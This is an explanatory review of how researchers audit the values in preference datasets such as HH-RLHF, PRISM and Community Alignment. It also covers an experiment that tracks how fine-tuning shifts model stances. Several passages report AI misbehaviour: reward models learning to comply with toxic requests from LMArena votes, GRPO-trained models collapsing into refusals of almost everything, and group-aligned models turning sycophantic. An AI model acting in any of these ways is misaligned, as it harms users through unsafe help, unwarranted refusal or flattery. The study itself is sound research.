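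The categories also record a text's topic, not which side it takes. In the example about women, the response marked as chosen goes along with the request and suggests changing the definition of a woman. A response that objected to the request would probably also fall under civility and tolerance. The two responses in a pair can therefore express opposite values and have the same label.

Obi and colleagues used their labels to train a classifier, a version of the language model RoBERTa, which was right about 80% of the time on labelled texts it had not seen. People who checked 500 of its later classifications agreed with 84%. The classifier did best on justice and rights and worst on empathy and helpfulness. The team ran it on all 338,704 texts in HH-RLHF, half chosen and half rejected, and on two other datasets.

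| Category | HH-RLHF chosen | HH-RLHF rejected | WebGPT Comparisons | Alpaca GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wisdom and knowledge | 33.84% | 33.71% | 78.17% | 66.56% |
| Information seeking | 31.71% | 31.82% | 5.67% | 26.45% |
| Justice, human and animal rights | 1.76% | 1.76% | 0.04% | 0.17% |

Only the HH-RLHF columns compare chosen with rejected responses. WebGPT Comparisons, an OpenAI dataset of answers to questions, also contains pairs, but the auditors classified only the first answer in each pair. For Alpaca GPT-4, they classified each instruction together with a single output, so there were no pairs to compare.

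The HH-RLHF columns are almost identical, but they are totals for the whole dataset, so they are only limited evidence that paired chosen and rejected responses express the same values. If a text scores 1 when it belongs to a category and 0 otherwise, the net value difference is the chosen share minus the rejected share, which is 0.0013 for wisdom and knowledge and zero for justice and rights. Pairs that differ in opposite directions cancel out, so the totals don't show how many pairs differ.

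The classifier may also have missed differences between paired responses because it processed at most 128 tokens of each text, or about a hundred words. Each text in HH-RLHF is a whole conversation, and the chosen and rejected versions are the same until the final response. If the team cut long texts off at the end, as is usual, the classifier would often have received identical text for both versions.

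### Distances between stances

Bhatia and colleagues compare the two responses in each pair using the stance measure they apply to models. They start from 550 questions on eleven contested topics, including abortion, immigration, climate action, the death penalty and religion. The questions come from PRISM, a dataset of conversations that people from 75 countries had with language models. An embedding model converts these questions and every example in a preference dataset into vectors (lists of numbers), so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. They keep the examples whose cosine similarity to at least one question is 0.5 or higher, where 1 means that the two vectors point in the same direction.

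GPT-4o then estimates the probabilities of the three stances for each retrieved text, which form the text's stance distribution. The value gap of a pair is the Euclidean, or straight-line, distance between its two distributions:

$$d = \sqrt{\sum_s \big(p_w(s) - p_l(s)\big)^2}$$

Here $s$ runs over the three stances, and $p_w(s)$ and $p_l(s)$ are the probabilities of stance $s$ for the chosen and rejected responses. The table below shows two invented pairs on immigration, with probabilities in the order support, neutral, oppose.

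| Pair | Chosen | Rejected | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar stances | (0.70, 0.25, 0.05) | (0.60, 0.35, 0.05) | 0.14 |
| Opposite stances | (0.90, 0.08, 0.02) | (0.05, 0.10, 0.85) | 1.19 |

In the first pair, two of the probabilities differ by 0.10 and the third is the same, so the distance is the square root of 0.02, about 0.14. The largest possible distance is the square root of 2, about 1.41, which occurs when GPT-4o assigns a probability of 1 to one stance for the first response and a probability of 1 to a different stance for the second.

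Bhatia and colleagues found that the distance was very small for most of the retrieved pairs in both UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF. The measure can detect large gaps, since it gave large distances for many of the pairs the team had generated to contrast in values. GPT-4o's labels also seem fairly reliable. Two of the researchers agreed with it on 92% of a sample of 100 model responses, and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the same label for 93% of 25,000 responses. However, these checks used responses the team had generated from its own models, not pairs from the datasets.

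Swapping the chosen and rejected responses doesn't change the distance between them, so the distances can't show whether small gaps consistently favour one side and add up, as in the invented Faint dataset, or cancel out.

The measure also treats neutrality oddly. When the labels are certain, "support" is as far from "neutral" as it is from "oppose" (1.41 in both cases). The "neutral" label also covers two different kinds of response. When Bhatia and colleagues examined 500 neutral examples from WildChat, a set of real chatbot conversations they used for SFT, 62% were refusals and 38% were balanced discussions. The distance between a refusal and a thoughtful account of both sides would be near zero, although many people would say the two express different values.

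The team filtered its own 550 questions to keep those that raise a question of value, but it retrieved dataset examples by similarity of subject. A question about the current immigration rate could pass the threshold, and both responses to it would normally be neutral. A small typical distance could therefore mean that the responses are alike or that few of the prompts invite a stance. The team also asked GPT-4o for the stance of the "conversation". If this includes the user's message, which is the same for both responses, the two distributions would be more similar than the responses are.

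The eleven topics leave out a lot, including honesty, privacy, kindness and willingness to help with a crime. They may also make up a fairly small part of the data. For a later experiment, Bhatia and colleagues took 9,453 prompts on these topics from UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF, which is roughly 8% of the about 122,000 pairs in their versions of the two datasets. This is only a rough estimate, because the selection may have missed some prompts and counted others twice.

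### Finding differences without a list of values

Movva and colleagues identify differences that recur between paired responses, then check which ones predict the labels, rather than choosing the values in advance.

1. An embedding model converts each response into 1,536 numbers, and the researchers subtract one response's numbers from the other's.
2. A sparse autoencoder, which is a small neural network, learns to reconstruct these differences from 32 features, using only about four of them for any one pair. With so few features available, each has to capture a difference that recurs across many pairs.
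3. GPT-5 reads five pairs in which a feature is strong and describes what separates the responses, for example that one of them uses emojis.
4. A smaller version of GPT-5 applies the description to 300 other pairs. The researchers discard the feature if these judgements don't correlate significantly with the feature's values.

None of these steps uses the labels. They produce what Movva and colleagues call measurable preferences, the differences about which a dataset could reveal a preference. To find the expressed preferences, which are those the labels actually reveal, the researchers fit a logistic regression:

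$$\Pr(A \succ B) = \sigma\big(a + b_j z_j + c\,\ell\big)$$

Here $z_j$ is how much more of feature $j$ response $A$ has than response $B$, and $\ell$ is the difference in their word counts. The fitted numbers are $a$, $b_j$ and $c$. Including $\ell$ prevents a feature from getting credit merely because it is more common in longer responses. The researchers convert each result into a change in win rate, which is how much more often a response wins when it has more of the feature than when it has less, at the same length.

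They applied the method to HH-RLHF, PKU-SafeRLHF, Community Alignment, PRISM and three other datasets: LMArena, where website visitors compare answers from two models; a collection of Reddit comments ranked by votes; and the preference data for Tulu 3, an open model. They first removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics problems, so their results don't measure how much of each dataset concerns values.

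The table gives some of their results, mostly for features with some connection to values. The last column is the change in win rate multiplied by the share of pairs in which the feature occurs. If the response with more of the feature scores 1 and the other scores 0, this product is the net value difference, and the average gap is that share of pairs.

| Dataset | Feature of the response | Share of pairs | Change in win rate (points) | Net difference |
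|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Engages with violent or illegal requests instead of refusing | 9% | −14 | −0.013 |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | 23% | −14 | −0.032 |
| PRISM | Keeps a neutral, formal tone and avoids partisan language | 10% | +9 | +0.009 |
| PRISM | Asserts definite opinions | 23% | −8 | −0.018 |
| PRISM | Won't express personal opinions on controversial topics | 20% | −14 | −0.028 |
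| LMArena | Refuses the user's request | 16% | −31 | −0.050 |
| LMArena | Avoids sexual roleplay or descriptions | 9% | −14 | −0.013 |
| LMArena | Uses headings, lists and bold text | 45% | +19 | +0.086 |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | 13% | −34 | −0.044 |
| Community Alignment | Frames things optimistically, without critique | 10% | +12 | +0.012 |
| Reddit | Gives a definite, unqualified answer | 12% | +8 | +0.010 |

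Most of the net differences are small, and the largest is for formatting. In Community Alignment, writing in paragraphs instead of bullet points lowers the win rate by 48 points, a larger effect than any value-related feature in the table has. This fits the idea that style accounts for much of what preference fine-tuning can learn. Still, the value-related differences aren't zero. HH-RLHF annotators tended to reject responses that went along with violent or illegal requests, consistently enough to push a model towards refusing.

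LMArena voters' strongest preference was against refusals. Movva and colleagues examined the pairs that differed most on refusal and found that one response correctly refused a toxic request, while the other often contained unsafe content. Voters overwhelmingly chose the less safe response. A reward model trained on LMArena data picked the right answer in 8.9% of cases on a safety test where guessing would get 25%. After the researchers reversed the labels of the 1,000 pairs that differed most on refusal, accuracy rose to 46.2%, with no significant loss on other skills. So a fairly small number of ordinary pairs can determine what a reward model learns about safety. The experiment doesn't show how much a language model trained with that reward model would change.

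Value-laden prompts aren't enough to ensure that responses differ in their values, as PRISM and Community Alignment show. Annotators for both datasets were told to start conversations guided by their values. The PRISM responses came from 21 models and differ mainly in style, tone and whether they engage with the question at all. The Community Alignment responses came from one model instructed to write four answers with diverse values, and they differ more in content, such as whether they discuss social justice. PRISM's annotators liked neutral language but disliked responses that declined to give an opinion, a distinction that is lost when a stance measure groups both as neutral.

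A preference in the table also may not reflect anyone's values. After reading examples from Community Alignment, Movva and colleagues concluded that annotators rejected responses that brought up sustainability because it had nothing to do with the prompts. Political opposition seems a less likely explanation, since 75% of the annotators placed themselves in the centre or on the left. A reward model could still learn to penalise any mention of sustainability, even for prompts where the environment matters.

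Annotators disagreed most about format. The researchers estimated a separate effect for each Community Alignment annotator who had labelled enough pairs, and modelled these effects as a bell curve. From this curve, they estimated that about 18% of annotators preferred paragraphs to lists, unlike the majority, and that around 10% preferred responses that emphasise sustainability. The sustainability preference varied with annotators' politics. Some of the signal on values therefore cancels out within a single dataset, and mixing datasets can cancel more. For example, combining HH-RLHF with LMArena data trains a model both to refuse harmful requests and to comply with them.

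The method is better at finding differences than at ruling them out. With only 32 features per dataset, a rare but sharp disagreement over values might not get a feature. Embeddings may also place two essays on opposite sides of the abortion debate close together, because they share a subject and much of their vocabulary. Movva and colleagues found that predicting labels from the features achieved 93% of an ordinary reward model's improvement over chance on LMArena, but only 30% on HH-RLHF. The features may therefore have missed values that influence the HH-RLHF labels.

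The annotators' own explanations give some support for these features. Some Community Alignment annotators wrote down why they preferred a response. About 60% of their explanations matched at least one of the four most active features for the pair, compared with 33% for four random inactive features.

### Testing pairs against written principles

Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, took a set of explicit principles and asked what each of them implied for each pair. They used 21 principles from Collective Constitutional AI, a project that collected rules for chatbots from the public. GPT-4o considered one principle at a time and said which of the two responses followed it better, or that neither clearly did. Every pair then falls into one of three groups:

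- Consensus: at least one principle favours a response, and no principle favours the other.
- Conflict: at least two principles favour different responses.
- Indifference: no principle favours either response.

If a user with a headache asks for help, a principle of being helpful might conflict with a principle of referring people to experts, because the first favours "take an aspirin" and the second favours "see a doctor". A pair can count as consensus even if only one principle favours a response and the other twenty favour neither.

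In the test sets of PKU-SafeRLHF and the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF, principles conflicted in about 15–20% of pairs. The rest were cases of consensus, where the responses differ on at least one principle, or indifference, where GPT-4o detected no difference on any. The responses therefore differ on something the principles cover in at least 15–20% of pairs. That is much more than a reader might expect from the stance distances, though these pairs come from data about harm and not from questions about public policy.

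Buyl and colleagues also checked how often the human labels went against a consensus, and they call such choices arbitrary. The table shows this rate for people, for reward models trained on the same human labels, and for language models before and after RLHF with those reward models. Choosing at random would go against the consensus 50% of the time.

| Who or what chose | HH-RLHF harmlessness | PKU-SafeRLHF |
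|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | 28.9% | 14.4% |
| Llama-3 8B reward model | 21.8% | 13.6% |
| Mistral-7B reward model | 22.9% | 13.1% |
| Llama-3 8B before RLHF | 66.1% | 48.2% |
| Llama-3 8B after RLHF | 67.3% | 50.3% |
| Mistral-7B before RLHF | 8.0% | 58.7% |
| Mistral-7B after RLHF | 9.1% | 60.1% |

The human labels clearly tend to favor the response that the consensus supports. If a response scores 1 for having the consensus on its side and 0 otherwise, the net difference over the consensus pairs is 0.42 for HH-RLHF and 0.71 for PKU-SafeRLHF. These differences are much larger than those calculated from Movva and colleagues' results, partly because they exclude pairs without a consensus. They also combine 21 principles, so they don't show how strongly the labels support any one principle.

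"Arbitrary" may be too harsh a word for the remaining labels. An annotator might have had a good reason that isn't among the 21 principles, or GPT-4o might have misapplied one. When GPT-4o itself chose between the responses, it went against the consensus in fewer than 1% of cases, as expected, since the consensus came from its own judgements. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so in 9.3% of cases on HH-RLHF and DeepSeek-V3 in 15.6%. Other capable models therefore disagreed with GPT-4o fairly often, though considerably less than the human annotators did.

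The reward models followed the principles at least as well as the people whose labels they learned from, so the pairs contained a usable signal. Yet the rows for the language models show hardly any change in their choices after RLHF with these reward models. Buyl and colleagues conclude that RLHF may not be enough to pass human priorities on to a language model.

This is weak evidence for the algorithmic explanation. The researchers showed the language models both responses and asked which was better, but training may change what a model writes without changing how it judges other texts. The small models also seem to be unreliable judges. Mistral-7B went against the consensus in 8% of cases on one safety dataset and 59% on the other, counting only the pairs for which it stated a preference.

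### How far the audits agree

All four audits include HH-RLHF, and their results seem to conflict. Obi and colleagues found nearly the same mix of categories in chosen and rejected texts, and Bhatia and colleagues found mostly small differences in stance. But Movva and colleagues found a recurring difference over violent and illegal requests, and Buyl and colleagues found many harmlessness pairs in which principles favoured different responses.

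These findings are compatible because they concern different values. When a user asks for help with a burglary, one response can help and the other refuse, while neither takes a position on immigration or the death penalty. Paired responses in HH-RLHF seem to differ little in their values on contested public questions and more on safety, where the labels also lean consistently towards refusing. If the data explanation is right, training on HH-RLHF should change what a model refuses more than its stances on public questions.

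Bhatia and colleagues cite audits by Obi and colleagues and by Movva and colleagues as earlier evidence of limited contrast in values. The first audit supports this only in the sense that the dataset's totals balance. The second supports it for some datasets, such as PRISM, where differences in style and tone are prominent, but Movva and colleagues found more contrast in Community Alignment. Bhatia and colleagues also say that most pairs in standard datasets differ mainly in style. This is plausible because formatting strongly predicts the labels elsewhere, but a small difference in stance doesn't by itself show that the remaining differences are stylistic.

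The evidence on UltraFeedback is thinner because none of the other three audits covered it. The claim that its paired responses barely differ in values therefore rests on the stance distances alone. This is plausible, since UltraFeedback's scoring rules don't favour a side on contested issues. But none of these audits included a search of UltraFeedback for the kinds of difference that researchers found in HH-RLHF when they looked beyond a fixed list of topics.

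## Surveys of annotators: what people prefer when the responses offered are alike

An annotator can only choose between the responses on offer. If both responses about closing the town centre favour the ban, someone who opposes it can pick the shorter or politer one, but the label won't record their opposition. The choice of candidates therefore limits which differences in values the labels can record. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who writes "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people would like a reply that draws on their faith, and others would like a secular one. If the model that writes the candidates almost always offers secular comfort, the dataset will contain little sign of the preference for religious replies, however many annotators share it.

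### People vary more than models do

To see how common this problem is, Zhang, Milli and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people, 3,000 in each of the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, with nationally representative samples. They focused on two dimensions that Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel derived from the World Values Survey, a long-running international survey:

- Traditional versus secular-rational values: religion, family ties and deference to authority, against reason, individual autonomy and openness to social change.
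- Survival versus self-expression values: economic and physical security, against diversity, tolerance and a say in decisions.

The 60 prompts were ordinary requests, such as asking how to get over stage fright or what to buy for a five-year-old niece. Each participant saw 20 of them, with four responses to each: one from each end of a value dimension, a balanced one, and the default answer of Meta's Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. About 70% of the prompts used the two Inglehart-Welzel dimensions. The researchers scored each choice as 1 for secular-rational or self-expression, 0.5 for balanced and 0 for traditional or survival, then averaged each person's scores. They also had 21 language models answer the same prompts and used GPT-4o to place the answers on the same scale.

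In all five countries, people's scores spread in every direction from the balanced middle. The models' English answers leaned almost exclusively towards secular-rational and self-expression values. Only 41% of the human scores fell within the models' range, meaning at or above the lowest model score on both dimensions. The models leaned less strongly in French, Italian and Portuguese, and in Hindi some shifted towards traditional and survival values.

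The 41% figure may exaggerate the lasting differences between people. If the prompts were evenly divided between the two dimensions, each participant saw about seven on each. The main analysis left out choices of the default answer, which Americans picked 61% of the time, so a typical American's score on a dimension would be based on about three choices. An average of three choices varies a lot by chance, whereas each model's score covers all the prompts. But people did choose traditional and survival answers when offered them, and the models seldom wrote them.

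### Why drawing more samples doesn't help much

Developers usually get candidate responses by sampling a model several times at a temperature (a setting for randomness) above zero. Zhang, Milli and colleagues found that, averaged across models, a set of four such samples contained an answer expressing traditional values only 15% of the time and one expressing survival values 30% of the time. Raising the temperature didn't reliably help, since more random wording doesn't necessarily produce more varied values.

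The samples are also independent of each other. If a model gives a traditional answer with probability $p$, the chance that $n$ samples include at least one is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

With $p$ at 4%, four samples include a traditional answer about 15% of the time. Raising that to 60% would take 23 samples, far more than an annotator could reasonably compare.

Negatively correlated (NC) sampling removes this independence, so that one kind of response in the set makes another of the same kind less likely. The researchers prompted one model for four responses at once "that represent diverse values". The model generates each response with the earlier ones in its context, so it can avoid repeating them. Coverage rose to 60% for traditional answers and 53% for survival answers, even though the prompt mentions neither. When a user wrote "I'm procrastinating, can we chat?", all four ordinary samples from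 GPT-4o began with "Of course!" and asked what was on the user's mind. In the NC set, one response proposed talking through the task the user was avoiding, and another said that slowing down was valuable in itself.

### What the change of candidates does to training

Zhang, Milli and colleagues then tested whether the candidate responses affect what a model learns. They took opening prompts from PRISM, 5,463 for training and 608 for testing, and built three datasets that differed only in their candidates: ordinary samples from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, PRISM's original responses from 21 models, and NC samples from the same Llama model. For each of the four values, GPT-4o marked as chosen the candidate that best expressed that value. The team trained two Llama models on the chosen responses with SFT and then applied DPO.

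The table shows results for the smaller model, which has 8 billion parameters. Each cell gives two win rates, the first after SFT and the second after DPO. The win rate is how often GPT-4o judged that the trained model expressed the target value more than the original model did, so 50% means no change.

| Target value | One model, ordinary samples | 21 models, ordinary samples | One model, NC samples |
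|---|---|---|---|
| Secular-rational | 51.3% → 52.8% | 49.9% → 52.7% | 57.0% → 70.1% |
| Traditional | 49.5% → 48.9% | 56.3% → 56.3% | 69.6% → 81.2% |
| Self-expression | 56.8% → 67.6% | 52.3% → 63.2% | 77.1% → 95.8% |
| Survival | 46.9% → 50.9% | 61.4% → 61.6% | 73.9% → 80.8% |

DPO on ordinary candidates did move the model towards self-expression, so the paper's conclusion that standard methods fail to learn these preferences from such candidates is a little too strong. Still, NC samples from a single model worked much better than ordinary samples from 21 models. SFT on more varied examples accounts for part of the gain, but DPO added another 7 to 19 percentage points. All of these DPO runs used a β of 0.05, so a weaker penalty can't explain the difference between the columns.

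This is fairly strong evidence that the data can limit preference fine-tuning. However, GPT-4o always favoured the same value within a dataset, so the net value difference was about as large as the candidate responses allowed. Human annotators who disagree with each other would produce a smaller difference.

The team also tried group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that compares several of the model's own responses to a prompt. NC samples again did better, but the penalty β often differed between the datasets. At low β, models trained with ordinary candidates tended to collapse into refusals or answer "no" to almost everything, so the researchers raised β for those runs. In one comparison with equal penalties, the 8-billion-parameter model trained towards traditional values at β = 0.1 had a win rate of 51.2% with ordinary samples from one model and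 82.7% with NC samples.

Results from the larger model, with 70 billion parameters, hint that the penalty matters too. With NC samples and β = 0.05, its win rates were 79.4% for traditional values and 88.4% for survival values. At β = 0.4, they were only 54.6% for secular-rational values and 63.7% for self-expression values. But the target values also differ, and a model that already leans secular-rational has less room to move that way.

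### The Community Alignment dataset

Zhang, Milli and colleagues used NC sampling to build Community Alignment, which has 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 annotators in the same five countries. About 66% of the comparisons are in languages other than English, and annotators explained their choice in 44% of them. The median annotator made 67 comparisons. At least ten people judged responses to each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can see how opinions differ on a single prompt. In the first turn of a conversation, annotators chose among three NC responses and a default Llama answer. In later turns, all four were NC responses.

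The annotators are less representative than the survey participants. They tend to be highly educated, and all of them needed some English. Of those in India, 69% are men. The released data include a subset of 2,215 people balanced by age, gender and ethnicity, but not by education. When the team generated the 1,146 preset prompts, it told the model to avoid politics and human rights, so contested public questions enter the dataset mainly through prompts the annotators wrote themselves.

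### How much annotators differ on value-laden questions

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) gives a more direct view of disagreement over contested topics. It contains 8,011 conversations between 1,500 people born in 75 countries and 21 language models. The researchers asked each person for two conversations on any subject, two about something that reflected their values, and two about something controversial in their community. Up to four models answered the opening message, and the participant rated each answer on a sliding scale from "Terrible" to "Perfect".

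Before the conversations, participants rated how important various qualities were in a language model. They largely agreed on factuality, fluency and helpfulness, with average ratings between 86 and 89 out of 100. They disagreed more about whether a model should reflect their own values. The average rating for this was 54 with a standard deviation of 26, as many people cared a lot about it and many others hardly cared at all.

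Participants also disagreed about which models were best. One model ranked seven places lower among participants in Asia than it did overall, and another ranked seven places higher among those in Africa. In the representative US sample, the model that people chose most often was the favourite in only 45% of the opening turns where it appeared, compared with the 25% expected by chance. Differences remained when people asked nearly the same question, as when seven religious and seven non-religious participants asked whether God exists.

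These results don't show that values caused the disagreement, because the models also differed in style and ability. Kirk and colleagues found that length, formatting and refusals affected the ratings, but explained only about 6% of their variation. In PRISM, participants gave closer ratings to responses that were more alike. After the opening turn, both responses came from the model the participant had rated highest, and they were more similar in style and content.

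### Taste, ambiguity and values as causes of disagreement

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) looked for the causes of disagreement in two datasets where several annotators compared each pair of responses. After leaving out pairs where no one had more than a slight preference, they found that annotators favoured different responses in 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. They then read samples of these pairs and recorded the likely causes, often more than one per pair.

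| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Ambiguous request | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |
| Refusal on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| One refusal against another | 20% | 0% |

Most of these disagreements concern taste or what the user meant. The list has no separate category for moral or political values. The closest are the categories about refusals. In one example, one response rejects physical discipline for pets and the other describes acceptable forms of it.

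People may often disagree about values even if these surveys rarely show it. Annotators can only disagree about something that differs between the two responses, and most of the prompts were ordinary user requests. If both responses express the same values, a devout annotator and an atheist can only disagree about other differences, such as the use of bullet points.

### What pooling does to a 55–45 split

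If 100 people compare a secular reply to the bereaved user with a religious one, and 55 choose the secular reply, a dataset that keeps only the majority's choice records one label for the secular reply, as it would if all 100 had agreed. Training on many such labels can make the model give secular replies well over 55% of the time.

If the dataset keeps all 100 labels, the best-fitting reward difference is log(55/45), or about 0.2. At the optimum, a model that started with an even mix would give the secular reply 55% of the time at β = 1, 88% at β = 0.1 and 98% at β = 0.05. *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) describes standard post-training as selecting one perspective from conflicting preferences. That description fits majority voting and low β, but not β = 1. Even at β = 1, a religious user gets a religious reply only by chance. Serving both groups requires information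 about who made each choice, which PRISM and Community Alignment keep.

Real reward models also have trouble recognising divided opinion. Zhang, Wang and colleagues trained one on HelpSteer2's pooled ratings, which run from 1 to 5. It scored the two responses in a pair 1.57 points apart when annotators agreed and 1.22 points apart when they disagreed. Training on every annotator's rating separately didn't solve the problem. A model that predicted a range of scores for each response was better at telling pairs that annotators disagreed on from pairs they agreed on.

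### The costs of more varied candidates

Variety may make responses worse. In the five-country survey, the default Llama answer was one of four options, and people chose it between 35% (India) and 61% (United States) of the time. Many evidently liked the ordinary answer better than one written to express a particular value. A model told to produce diverse values may also bring them in where they don't belong. Movva and colleagues' reading of the sustainability examples in Community Alignment suggests this happened. Keeping a default answer among the candidates helps, because annotators can choose it over the varied ones, but Community Alignment includes one only in the first turn. The win rates in the training experiment measure a single value, so they can't show whether the answers became less useful.

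Varied candidates may also express positions that developers don't want. The instructions for the GPT-4o judge, for example, link survival values to ethnocentrism and low tolerance. Zhang, Milli and colleagues reply that they don't recommend steering models towards every preference and that personalisation may need bounds, but they consider the ability to represent different preferences a necessary intermediate step. This is a good argument for collecting varied data, since a developer can exclude a position after seeing how many people hold it, but it doesn't settle which positions to exclude.

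### Values learned from such data

To measure what a model learns from this kind of data, Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *PLURAL*, trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO on Community Alignment and compared its answers to 900 dilemmas with national scores from GLOBE, a study of cultural values based on surveys of managers. The training brought the model moderately closer to India's profile but not to Brazil's. This isn't very surprising, because the five-country survey had found large differences within countries and little difference between them on everyday prompts, so pooled choices from one country may contain little that is distinctive of it.

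Agarwal and colleagues also built a dataset, PLURAL, from the survey answers of 100 people in each of 20 countries. Language models turned each person's answers into realistic prompts, each with a preferred response that matched the person's values and a rejected one that took a contrasting stance. Training on one country's pairs reduced the model's average distance from that country's GLOBE profile by between 15.7% (Japan) and 27.7% (India). In blind comparisons, evaluators in India, Brazil and Japan judged the trained model's answer more typical of their country about 66% of the time. The model's score on gender egalitarianism barely changed, possibly because this dimension conflicts with safety norms already trained into the model.

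Values learned this way can also affect answers to other kinds of question. *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy* (2026) used survey items to align models with Democrats or Republicans, then gave them posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. In one workplace dispute, the Democrat-aligned model excused the writer and blamed the employer, while the Republican-aligned model defended workplace policy. Both training sets had included the same survey question, with opposite answers marked as chosen. This example was picked partly for its clarity, so it does not show how common the effect is.

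Contrasting pairs didn't remove every limit in the PLURAL experiments. A simple classifier could identify a person's country from the generated responses 78% of the time, against 20% by chance, so the pairs did contain national differences. But the models trained with DPO on different countries kept only about 18% of the variation between the countries' GLOBE profiles. Models trained with SFT kept 30%, which suggests that the choice of algorithm matters. DPO penalizes a model for moving away from a reference model, but this can't be the only cause, because SFT has no such penalty and still lost most of the variation.

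## A controlled experiment that varies the value difference and the algorithm

The most direct test of the two explanations comes from Bhatia and colleagues, who varied both the preference pairs and the algorithm. They trained several small SFT models on ordinary instruction data, then applied PPO, DPO and SimPO both to ordinary preference pairs and to pairs written to contrast in values. They first posted the results in October 2025 and were still revising the paper in July 2026. Their finding about data is well supported, but their conclusions about the algorithms are harder to accept, partly because they conflict with some numbers in the paper's own tables.

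### Models, questions and judge

The experiment used four pretrained models: Llama 3 with 3 and 8 billion parameters, and Qwen3 with 4 and 8 billion. Each went through SFT separately on WildChat and on Alpaca, which produced eight SFT models. WildChat supplied 255,751 training examples from real conversations between users and GPT-3.5, some of them political. Alpaca supplied 46,801 task-like examples, which an older OpenAI model had generated from 175 human-written ones.

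To measure stances, the team built a set of 550 questions called V-PRISM from the roughly 8,100 prompts in PRISM.

1. GPT-4o turned statements into questions. A user's claim that abortion should always be legal and free, for example, became a question asking whether the model thinks so.
2. A clustering algorithm sorted the questions into 22 groups by meaning. The researchers kept the 11 groups on which people clearly hold different values, with 3,181 questions.
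3. GPT-4o removed questions that did not raise a value issue with several perspectives.
4. The researchers picked 50 questions at random from each group.

The topics are abortion, immigration, climate change, the death penalty, racism, religion, elections, economic and social policy, work, family, and gender and LGBTQ+ identity.

The researchers saved copies of each model, called checkpoints, during training. Each checkpoint answered every question five times, with at most 256 tokens per answer. GPT-4o, whose labels did well in the earlier checks, estimated the stances of the 2,750 answers. It judged each answer's stance on the topic rather than on the question, so answering "no" when asked whether to stop immigration counts as support for immigration. The token limit may cause some errors, because a long answer that is cut off before it states its position could look neutral.

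### Drift magnitude and drift time

Bhatia and colleagues call a change in a model's expressed values during training a value drift, and describe it with two numbers. Drift magnitude is the change in the average probability of one stance on one topic between two checkpoints:

$$M_s = v_{t'}(T)_s - v_t(T)_s$$

Here $v_t(T)_s$ is the average probability of stance $s$ on topic $T$ at checkpoint $t$, and $t'$ is the later checkpoint. If a model starts with 20% support, 70% neutral and 10% oppose, and ends with 50%, 45% and 5%, its drift magnitudes are +0.30, −0.25 and −0.05. Despite the name, a drift magnitude can be negative, and the three values for a topic add up to zero, apart from rounding.

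Drift time is the fraction of training it takes a stance to come within the 95% confidence interval of its highest or lowest value. If support peaks at 50%, with an interval from 46% to 54%, and first reaches 46% after 300 of 1,000 steps, the drift time is 0.3. A drift time of 1 means the stance was still moving when training stopped. When a stance barely moves, its drift time is mostly noise. In one PPO run, for example, support for immigration changed by 0.00 but had a drift time of 0.34.

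### What SFT does to stances

SFT changed stances quickly, and the two datasets had different effects. The table shows drift magnitudes for Llama 3B from the pretrained model to the end of SFT, in the order support, neutral, oppose.

| Topic | SFT on WildChat | SFT on Alpaca |
|---|---|---|
| Immigration | −0.12 / +0.38 / −0.26 | +0.15 / +0.01 / −0.15 |
| Abortion | −0.30 / +0.73 / −0.43 | +0.15 / +0.10 / −0.25 |
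| Climate change | −0.03 / +0.25 / −0.21 | +0.10 / 0.00 / −0.10 |

After training on WildChat, neutral answers became more common on all eleven topics, by 0.41 on average. Most of the drift times are 0.09, roughly the first saved checkpoint, so the change may have happened earlier. Bhatia and colleagues attribute the neutrality to GPT-3.5, which often declined to take sides. They attribute the more supportive answers after training on Alpaca to the agreeable tone of synthetic instruction data. By their measure, 67% of the Alpaca examples they examined supported the topic.

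The change appears in the answers to a question about closing the gates and stopping immigration. The pretrained Qwen 4B's answer was no, with praise for what immigrants contribute. The answer after SFT on Alpaca also opposed closing the gates, in a few short sentences. The answer after SFT on WildChat disclaimed personal opinions and summarised both sides. The model trained on WildChat has therefore learned to avoid taking a position at least as much as it has learned any view of immigration.

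### Preference fine-tuning on ordinary pairs

The team then trained the SFT models for three passes on 60,908 pairs from either UltraFeedback or HH-RLHF. The paper gives UltraFeedback results for three topics, again in the order support, neutral, oppose. These results are apparently for the Llama 3B model trained on WildChat.

| Algorithm | Abortion | Immigration | Climate change |
|---|---|---|---|
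| PPO | +0.05 / −0.05 / +0.01 | +0.11 / −0.10 / 0.00 | +0.20 / −0.18 / −0.01 |
| DPO | +0.07 / −0.13 / +0.06 | +0.02 / −0.12 / +0.10 | +0.01 / −0.10 / +0.10 |
| SimPO | +0.11 / −0.10 / 0.00 | +0.18 / −0.17 / −0.01 | +0.27 / −0.24 / −0.03 |

Bhatia and colleagues describe these changes as minimal and report a similar pattern for HH-RLHF. "Minimal" is a fair description of the change for abortion under PPO, but not for climate change under SimPO, where support rose by 27 percentage points. They also treat a smaller change as important when SFT causes it. Alpaca raised Llama 3B's support for immigration by 0.15, which they cite as evidence that SFT datasets give models different value profiles, but SimPO on UltraFeedback raised that support by 0.18. The changes from preference fine-tuning are clearly smaller than those from WildChat but comparable to those from Alpaca.

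Neutral answers became less common in all nine cells. UltraFeedback's scores reward helpfulness and following instructions, so a response that avoids the question probably tends to lose to one that answers it. A model that learns to answer will express whatever stance it leans towards, even if no pair contrasts two stances. The decline in neutral answers may therefore have little to do with the stances in the pairs.

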